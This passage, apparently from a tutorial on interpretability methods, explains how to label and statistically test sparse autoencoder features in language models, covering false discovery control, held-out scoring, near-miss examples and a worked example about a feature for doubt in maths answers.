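The class labels already exist, so a program can count 100 spans as easily as 20. But the last column assumes that the share stays at 75% further down the list. If it falls towards 50%, as it would for a feature linked to wrong answers only at its highest activations, a longer list can make the link harder to detect.

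The alternative is to test fewer features. The researcher can search all 16,384 on half of the answers, choose five, and then count their top spans in the other half. She has to choose the five before looking at the second half. The threshold is then 0.05/5, or 0.01, and a feature passes if at least 16 of its top 20 spans come from wrong answers. A feature with a true share of 75% passes 41% of the time with 20 held-out spans and 82% of the time with 40, where it needs 28. If she instead retested all 339 features that had 15 or more wrong answers by chance, about seven would do so again.

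### Controlling the false discovery rate

Someone looking for candidates to study further may not mind a few false positives as long as most of the list is sound. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the features that a method selects. To keep it below a chosen level $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

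$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

and selects the first $i$ features. In effect, it compares the number of features expected to pass a threshold by chance with the number that did pass.

Suppose 500 of the 16,384 features have a true share of 90%, and the rest are unrelated to correctness. With $q$ at 10%, the procedure would typically accept features with 17 or more wrong answers out of 20. That selects about 434 of the 500 real features and 20 false ones. Bonferroni would select about 61 real features and almost certainly no false ones. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, which researchers can't assume when features compete for activation or share spans.

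### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate with a method designed for correlated features. The method creates a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they carry no additional information about the class. A classifier then receives both the originals and the knockoffs, and each feature gets a score:

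$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight the classifier gives to the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives to the knockoff. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, either weight is equally likely to be the larger, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many false ones lie at or above $t$. The method selects every feature above the smallest $t$ for which

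$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

Enkhbayar applied this to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using an SAE with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-70M. The method needs more sentences than features, so he kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With $q$ at 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 scored −0.158 or lower.

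The guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if activations followed a multidimensional bell curve, but SAE activations are never negative and many are exactly zero. One of his top ten features was active on only 5% of the inputs. The knockoffs may therefore differ from the originals in ways the classifier can use, and the actual false discovery rate could be above 10%. He also reports results from a single random seed, and another draw of knockoffs might lead to a somewhat different set of selected features.

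Enkhbayar also draws conclusions that the method doesn't support. He concludes that about 75% of the features carry no information about sentiment, but a feature can fail the test because the test is too weak or because another feature carries the same information. He describes the features with strongly negative scores as misleading, although about half the features that add nothing should score below zero under this method. The average score of the selected features was 5.4 times the average magnitude of the others' scores, but a large gap is inevitable when features are selected by that same score. As he acknowledges, none of this tests a label, because the method links features to sentiment without showing what they respond to.

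### After a feature has beaten chance

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines what researchers can conclude about features that pass such a test. It uses SAEs on four layers of two small Pythia models. Each feature's concept is the next token most enriched when the feature is active, and the feature passes if the enrichment exceeds 4. To check the test, the researchers tried four kinds of null feature on each layer, including random directions and scrambled copies of real features, and all 16 failed, as they should.

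Sixteen failures are reassuring but not conclusive, because a test that wrongly accepted 17% of null features would still reject 16 in a row about 5% of the time. The comparison is also uneven, because the real features were the 150 most enriched on each layer, chosen from thousands, but nobody had searched thousands of random directions for the most enriched ones.

The researchers then removed each selected feature from the model's activations on new text and measured whether predictions of the feature's token worsened more than other predictions did. This happened for 45% of the 405 features they could test, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity but different tokens. Enrichment is therefore informative about a feature's causal role, but more than half of the strongly enriched features they tested did not show this effect.

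Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the test. On the two layers of the smaller model, the test detected 90% of directions built to affect a chosen token, and 40% of the real features passed. On the larger model, the built directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown. The researchers also activated features where they were normally inactive, and 70% of the features passed at least one of the two tests. The other 30% may still be reliable signs that a token is about to appear, which is all that enrichment measures.

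Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why no correction for multiple testing can close this gap. Ordinary prompts show how a model's output varies with its usual activations. An intervention can produce activations that no prompt produces, and two models that agree on every prompt can respond differently to them. In one example, which they say they chose after the main analysis, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first on observed activations barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

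An experiment on four models compared two ways of predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of an answer. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in activation, were right in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from correlations with the output were right in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. This may be partly because the correlations used only the last token of each prompt, so they predicted no change for features active elsewhere.

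## A procedure for characterising features systematically

Many of the errors described so far arise when someone makes a decision after seeing the results that depend on it. A researcher can prevent most of them by deciding earlier, or by leaving the decision to someone who can't see the results. The table lists nine steps in order.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the question, the corpus and the classes | Picking a corpus or class that suits the label |
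| 2. Choose features at random or by a stated rule | Showing only the features that made sense |
| 3. Split the documents into parts for labelling and testing | Testing a label on the spans it came from |
| 4. Draw spans from the top, from each quantile and from near-misses | Describing only the strongest activations, or naming too broad a concept |
| 5. Have readers who don't know the classes write the labels | Seeing what one expects to see |
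| 6. Freeze the labels | Adjusting a label until it passes |
| 7. Score the labels on held-out spans | Mistaking a summary of old spans for a prediction about new ones |
| 8. Add class counts, counterexamples and a baseline | Assuming a link with a class, confusing a concept with its usual wording, or being impressed by a score that a meaningless feature would also get |
| 9. Publish every feature examined, including the failures | Making a few successes look typical |

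### Choosing the question, the features and the documents

Finding out what activates a feature requires a broad sample of ordinary text. Testing whether the feature is linked to mistakes also requires answers labelled right or wrong, and the researcher should write down which group she expects to activate it more often.

Random selection is the simplest way to choose features, and it supports claims about the whole dictionary. *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, evaluated 64 randomly chosen features from each SAE. A rule such as "the 50 features that best separate the classes on the first half of the data" is also acceptable, but the results apply only to features chosen by that rule. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared 100 random features per SAE with the 100 whose removal did most damage to the model's predictions. In GPT-2, automatic labels predicted the activations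 of the random features with an average AUROC of 0.75, but the average for the other group was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two groups scored almost the same, 0.82 and 0.84.

The researcher should split the corpus by document, because two spans from the same document often share a subject and even phrases. If the corpus has several answers to one problem, they should all go in the same part. Three parts are better than two, because a label that fails its test has to be revised and then tested again on unused spans.

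### A physics study that kept its data apart

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, used separate data to find and test features in a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. They divided a million simulated events into five sets: 75% to train the SAE, 10% to check its reconstructions, 7% to find candidate features, 6% to test the candidates and 2% for experiments that changed the features' activations.

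The researchers assigned classes by calculating how much of each event's signal came from readings prone to noise, so nobody had to read examples. They called an event "clean" if very little of its signal came from such readings. A main candidate feature needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery set, and it had to keep separating the classes among events matched for properties such as brightness. The researchers then tested the candidates on the next set without changing the features or the thresholds.

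The study also published the candidates it rejected. The table shows four features, with enrichment measured in the top 1% of activations.

| Feature | Class | Enrichment | AUROC | Lowest AUROC after matching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean | 15.4 | 0.91 | 0.82 | Accepted |
| 946 | Clean | 15.2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | Rejected |
| 195 | Noise-prone | 7.1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Accepted |
| 261 | Noise-prone | 19.0 | 0.66 | 0.64 | Rejected |

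Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would have found feature 946 as convincing as 640, and would have preferred 261 to 195. But the rejection of 261 is debatable, because it was active on only 2.4% of events and its AUROC hardly fell after matching. It may be a precise feature that covers part of its class. A threshold of 0.75 would exclude most features of this kind, and nearly all features in text are rare. Readers can raise this objection only because the study listed the features that failed.

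Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also trained the SAE four times from different random starting points. A counterpart of feature 640 passed all the controls in three of the four SAEs. Feature 195 passed in the first, but in the others its counterpart either failed or did not exist.

### Drawing the spans

For text, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* provides a useful procedure to follow. It used quartile sampling and separate sets of articles, of about 500,000 tokens each, for writing and testing labels. Each example ended at the token in question and included up to 32 tokens before it, so later text could not influence the label.

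Inactive examples matter as much as active ones. A judge would reject a random passage about tax law whether the feature's label was "Golden Gate Bridge" or "bridges". Distinguishing between these labels requires a passage about another bridge. To find such passages automatically, the study used text on which the feature was inactive but a feature with a similar direction was active.

These harder examples lowered the average AUROC for random features in standard SAEs, across eight models, from 0.79 with random inactive text to 0.68. When the two language models that wrote and tested the labels swapped roles, the harder examples lowered it from 0.76 to 0.68.

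The difficulty of the near-misses depends on the size of the dictionary, so scores from dictionaries of different sizes aren't directly comparable. In a small dictionary, the nearest neighbour of a bridge feature might respond to rivers, while in a large one it might respond to the same bridge in a different kind of sentence. In the second case, the label may correctly describe a near-miss that doesn't activate the feature, which shows that the feature covers only part of its concept.

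### Writing the labels

At least two people should label each feature independently. They need to know which spans activate the feature most strongly and which come from lower quantiles, but not the class of any text or why anyone chose the feature. They should be allowed to answer "no pattern". A pattern that two readers find independently is less likely to be imaginary, as in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

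A language model can do this work, but like a person, it can read a pattern into a feature's top spans. Asking it to reason step by step may not help. When the research group EleutherAI tried this in 2024, the labelling model tended to focus on irrelevant details and then wrote vague labels.

One feature from the same study shows how much a label can depend on the evidence supplied. Llama 3 70B identified that the feature activated on function words and punctuation, but no pattern among them. After receiving a list of tokens that the feature makes more likely, such as "her" and "she", it changed its explanation to female pronouns. According to EleutherAI, the correct label is that the feature promotes gendered pronouns. This label is plausible, but no test on activating spans could confirm it, because it is a claim about the model's output.

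Some systems let a language model test and revise its own labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent with tools for generating, refining and ranking hypotheses about a feature. Revision can remove poor first guesses, but an agent that keeps revising a label until it passes has fitted the label to the test examples, so the final version needs a test on spans that were not used during revision. The prompt also describes the task as explaining patterns that the language model "learned to represent", which could encourage the agent to find a pattern in every feature.

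Once the readers have finished, the researcher freezes the labels by saving a dated copy that nobody changes. The copy should include rulings on borderline cases, such as whether a polite hedge counts as doubt. Without these rulings, a judge could interpret a label more narrowly or broadly during the test, even with its wording fixed.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The usual automated tests give a language model a label and measure how well it can predict the feature's activations.

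OpenAI researchers introduced the simulation method for neurons in 2023. The judge reads a text and predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. EleutherAI warns that it favours labels that are too broad. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't", but its label is just "stop". In 1,000 tokens, "stop" appears ten times after "don't" and ten times elsewhere. If the judge predicts the same activation for all 20, half its positive predictions are wrong, but the correlation is still 0.70.

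Detection is simpler. The judge reads whole spans and decides which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating spans, five from each decile, and 20 random inactive ones. With this mixture, a judge that accepted every span would be right 71% of the time, so the researchers used balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating spans accepted}}{\text{all activating spans}} + \frac{\text{inactive spans rejected}}{\text{all inactive spans}}\right)$$

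A judge that accepts every span or rejects every span now scores 50%. Detection doesn't test whether the label identifies the right part of the span. For example, the label "recipes" could score well for a feature that responds to the word "simmer" if few of the inactive spans were recipes.

Fuzzing also tests the position. The judge sees spans with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature. The label "recipes" would help little here, because it gives no reason to prefer "simmer" to "onions". Paulo and colleagues point out that labels that name the right word but ignore its context tend to do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the word is common, so the two tests together are more informative than either alone.

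Fuzzing works only if the judge can recognise incorrect marks. In EleutherAI's tests, the judge mostly could not, even though the incorrectly marked tokens were chosen at random from those that did not activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues also describe surprisal scoring, which measures how much the label improves a language model's predictions of a text, without requiring the judge to classify anything. A good label should improve predictions more for activating texts than for others.

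### Judging a feature without a label

A low score on any of these tests could mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that its label is bad. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the label. They count a feature as interpretable if a person who has seen some activating examples can tell new activating examples from non-activating ones.

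In the first method, intruder detection, a judge sees five spans of 32 tokens. Four of them activate the feature and come from the same decile of its activations. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The judge has to pick the intruder, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The activating tokens are marked in the four spans, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder.

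Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% in the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83.

In a variation on this test, all five spans activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd span 51% of the time when it came from the lowest decile and the other four came from the highest. It found a span from the highest decile among four from the lowest only about 13% of the time, perhaps because the weak spans had so little in common that the strong one did not stand out. This method is therefore a quick way to check whether a feature's top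 spans resemble its weaker ones before anyone writes a label.

Intruder detection is a limited test of what a feature responds to. If all four activating spans are about bridges and the intruder is about tax, the judge will identify the intruder whether the feature responds to bridges in general or only to one particular bridge. The random marks may also reveal the intruder, for example if the real marks are all on nouns. Like a list of top spans, the test can't show how often the feature fails to activate when its concept is present.

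The second method, example embedding scoring, replaces the judge with a small model that turns each span into a vector. For an activating span with vector $\mathbf{q}$, it computes

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}_i^{+}) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}_i^{-})\right)$$

where the $\mathbf{e}_i^{+}$ are the vectors of other activating spans and the $\mathbf{e}_i^{-}$ those of inactive ones. A positive value means that the span is closer to its own group. A similar calculation for inactive spans supplies the rest of what is needed for an AUROC.

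This method is fast, and its scores correlated with the human intruder scores at 0.78. However, Paulo and Belrose first had to train the small model on another SAE's features that had scored well on detection and fuzzing. Without this training, the correlation was 0.42. The method may therefore work less well for kinds of features that score poorly on those tests.

### How much the score depends on the set-up

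*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* varied parts of the scoring process besides the corpus. The table gives the resulting intraclass correlations (below 0.5 is poor) for Pythia-160M and then Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The examples drawn | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
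| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Paraphrasing a label barely changed its simulation and detection scores, as one would hope, but it did change its fuzzing scores. All three scores depended heavily on which examples were drawn. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. A paper that presents its "most interpretable" features after a single draw may therefore be presenting features that scored highest because of the examples drawn.

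More examples should help where the problem is noise. If each draw has a reliability of 0.18 and the errors are independent, the average of ten draws has a reliability of about 0.68. By the same calculation, more draws would not help simulation, because its reliability was around zero.

The low figures for fuzzing seem to conflict with Paulo and Belrose's finding that human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing but only 0.48 with detection. But they averaged over 100 prompts per feature, which would remove much of the noise. Fuzzing and intruder detection also both show marked tokens to the judge, so part of their agreement may come from this shared format. Neither result is a good reason to use one test alone.

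The choice of language models can also affect how well a label scores. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the 100 most damaging GPT-2 features had an average AUROC of 0.47 when a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model judged them, but 0.67 when the models swapped roles. Some papers use one model for both tasks, as *Group-SAE* did with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A label that relies on that model's own associations might then score better than it would with another judge.

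As a minimum, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends that papers name the corpus and the labelling model, explain how they selected the examples, give the number of draws, and report at least one measure of stability. The easiest way to get such a measure is to repeat the scoring with new examples. Comparing labels from different runs can't replace this, because the labels remained similar even when their scores varied widely.

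### One feature from start to finish

Suppose a researcher has 30,000 answers that a language model wrote to maths problems. She wants to know what some of the model's features respond to and whether they activate more often on wrong answers. She divides the answers into three parts, each with 5,000 wrong and 5,000 right, and draws 40 features at random from those active on at least 200 answers in the first part.

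One of these features has top spans like "so the train covers 900 km in a minute, but that can't be right". Two readers see 30 activating spans from the first part (ten from the top and five from each quartile) and ten near-misses. They don't know which answers are wrong. One writes "doubting the answer" and the other "uncertainty about a result". They then agree on "the writer expresses doubt", and the researcher freezes that label.

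She then takes 200 spans from the second part and shuffles them. A judge who knows only the label decides which ones fit it.

| Spans | Number | Fit the label | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating, 25 from each quartile | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Inactive, random | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| Inactive, near-misses | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Balanced accuracy is (80% + 90%)/2, or 85%, with the random spans as negatives, and (80% + 50%)/2, or 65%, with the near-misses. Pooling the two groups would give 75%, but that figure depends on the ratio of random spans to near-misses. She should report both results and the counts behind them. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% intervals are roughly 79% to 91% and 57% to 73%.

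Even the 85% overstates how good the label is. The quartiles contribute equally, so 80% is a fair estimate of the feature's precision, but its sensitivity depends on how rare the activations are. If the feature is active on 1% of spans, then 10,000 spans include 100 activating ones, of which about 80 express doubt. About 10% of the other 9,900, or 990, also express doubt. The feature would then be active on only 80 of the 1,070 spans that express doubt, a sensitivity of about 7%. This estimate is rough because the 10% comes from five spans out of 50, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%, and so with a sensitivity from about 16% down to 4%.

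The judge's errors suggest a better label. In 19 of the 25 near-misses that fit the label, the writer doubts something other than a result, such as the wording of the question or the best method. Of the 20 activating spans that don't fit, 14 come from the weakest quartile, and most are routine checks like "let me substitute this back in".

The researcher changes the label to "the writer rejects a result reached earlier in the same answer". Because she has now read the errors in the second part, she tests the new label on the third. She also uses 500 random spans this time to get a better estimate of sensitivity. Her report entry reads:

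| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Label | The writer rejects a result reached earlier in the same answer |
| Activating spans that fit | 78 of 100 (24 of 25 in the strongest quartile, 12 of 25 in the weakest) |
| Inactive spans that fit | 10 of 500 random spans, 9 of 50 near-misses |
| Balanced accuracy | 88% with random spans, 80% with near-misses |
| Estimated sensitivity | 28% |
| Wrong answers in the top 20 | 13, with a base rate of 50% (chance of at least this many: 0.13) |
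| Firing rates | 8.4% of wrong answers, 7.6% of right answers |
| Baseline | 51% on average when the 40 features exchange labels at random |
| Earlier label | "The writer expresses doubt": 85% with random spans, 65% with near-misses |
| Not tested | Other corpora, steering |

The new label is better supported, but the feature still misses most of the texts that fit it, so other features probably respond to the rest. The feature also has no clear link with mistakes, since a difference in firing rates this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. An unrelated label gets about 50% in the baseline, but that doesn't show whether a random direction could have produced an equally good feature. To test that, she would have to run features from a partly randomised SAE through the same steps.

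She publishes this entry with the entries for the other 39 features, including, say, 12 where the readers found no pattern and 6 where they disagreed.

### Cost and a smaller version

Model time is seldom the main expense. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated these prices per million features:

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a label | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | $125 | $2,540 |
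| Simulation | $4,700 | $96,000 |

The scoring prices are for a single prompt with five examples per feature, so a test with 70 examples would cost about 14 times as much. For a project like the one above, judging 200 spans for each of 40 features takes 1,600 such prompts, which would have cost about $4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human judges who spent ten seconds on each span would need about 22 hours. A reasonable compromise is to have a language model judge all the spans and a person judge a random sample, then report how often they agree.

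A student with an afternoon could examine ten random features instead of 40. She would split the documents into two parts, write each label from 20 spans in the first, and save the labels before opening the second. For each feature, a friend or a language model would then judge 20 activating spans, 20 random ones and 20 near-misses, which would take a person about ten minutes per feature. She could leave repeated draws, a second corpus and a randomised SAE for later, but she would still need held-out spans, near-misses and the full list of features. Without them, the result could be as misleading as a list of top spans.

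With 20 near-misses, an observed acceptance rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 70%. Twenty near-misses are therefore enough to identify labels that are much too broad, but not to rank the good ones.
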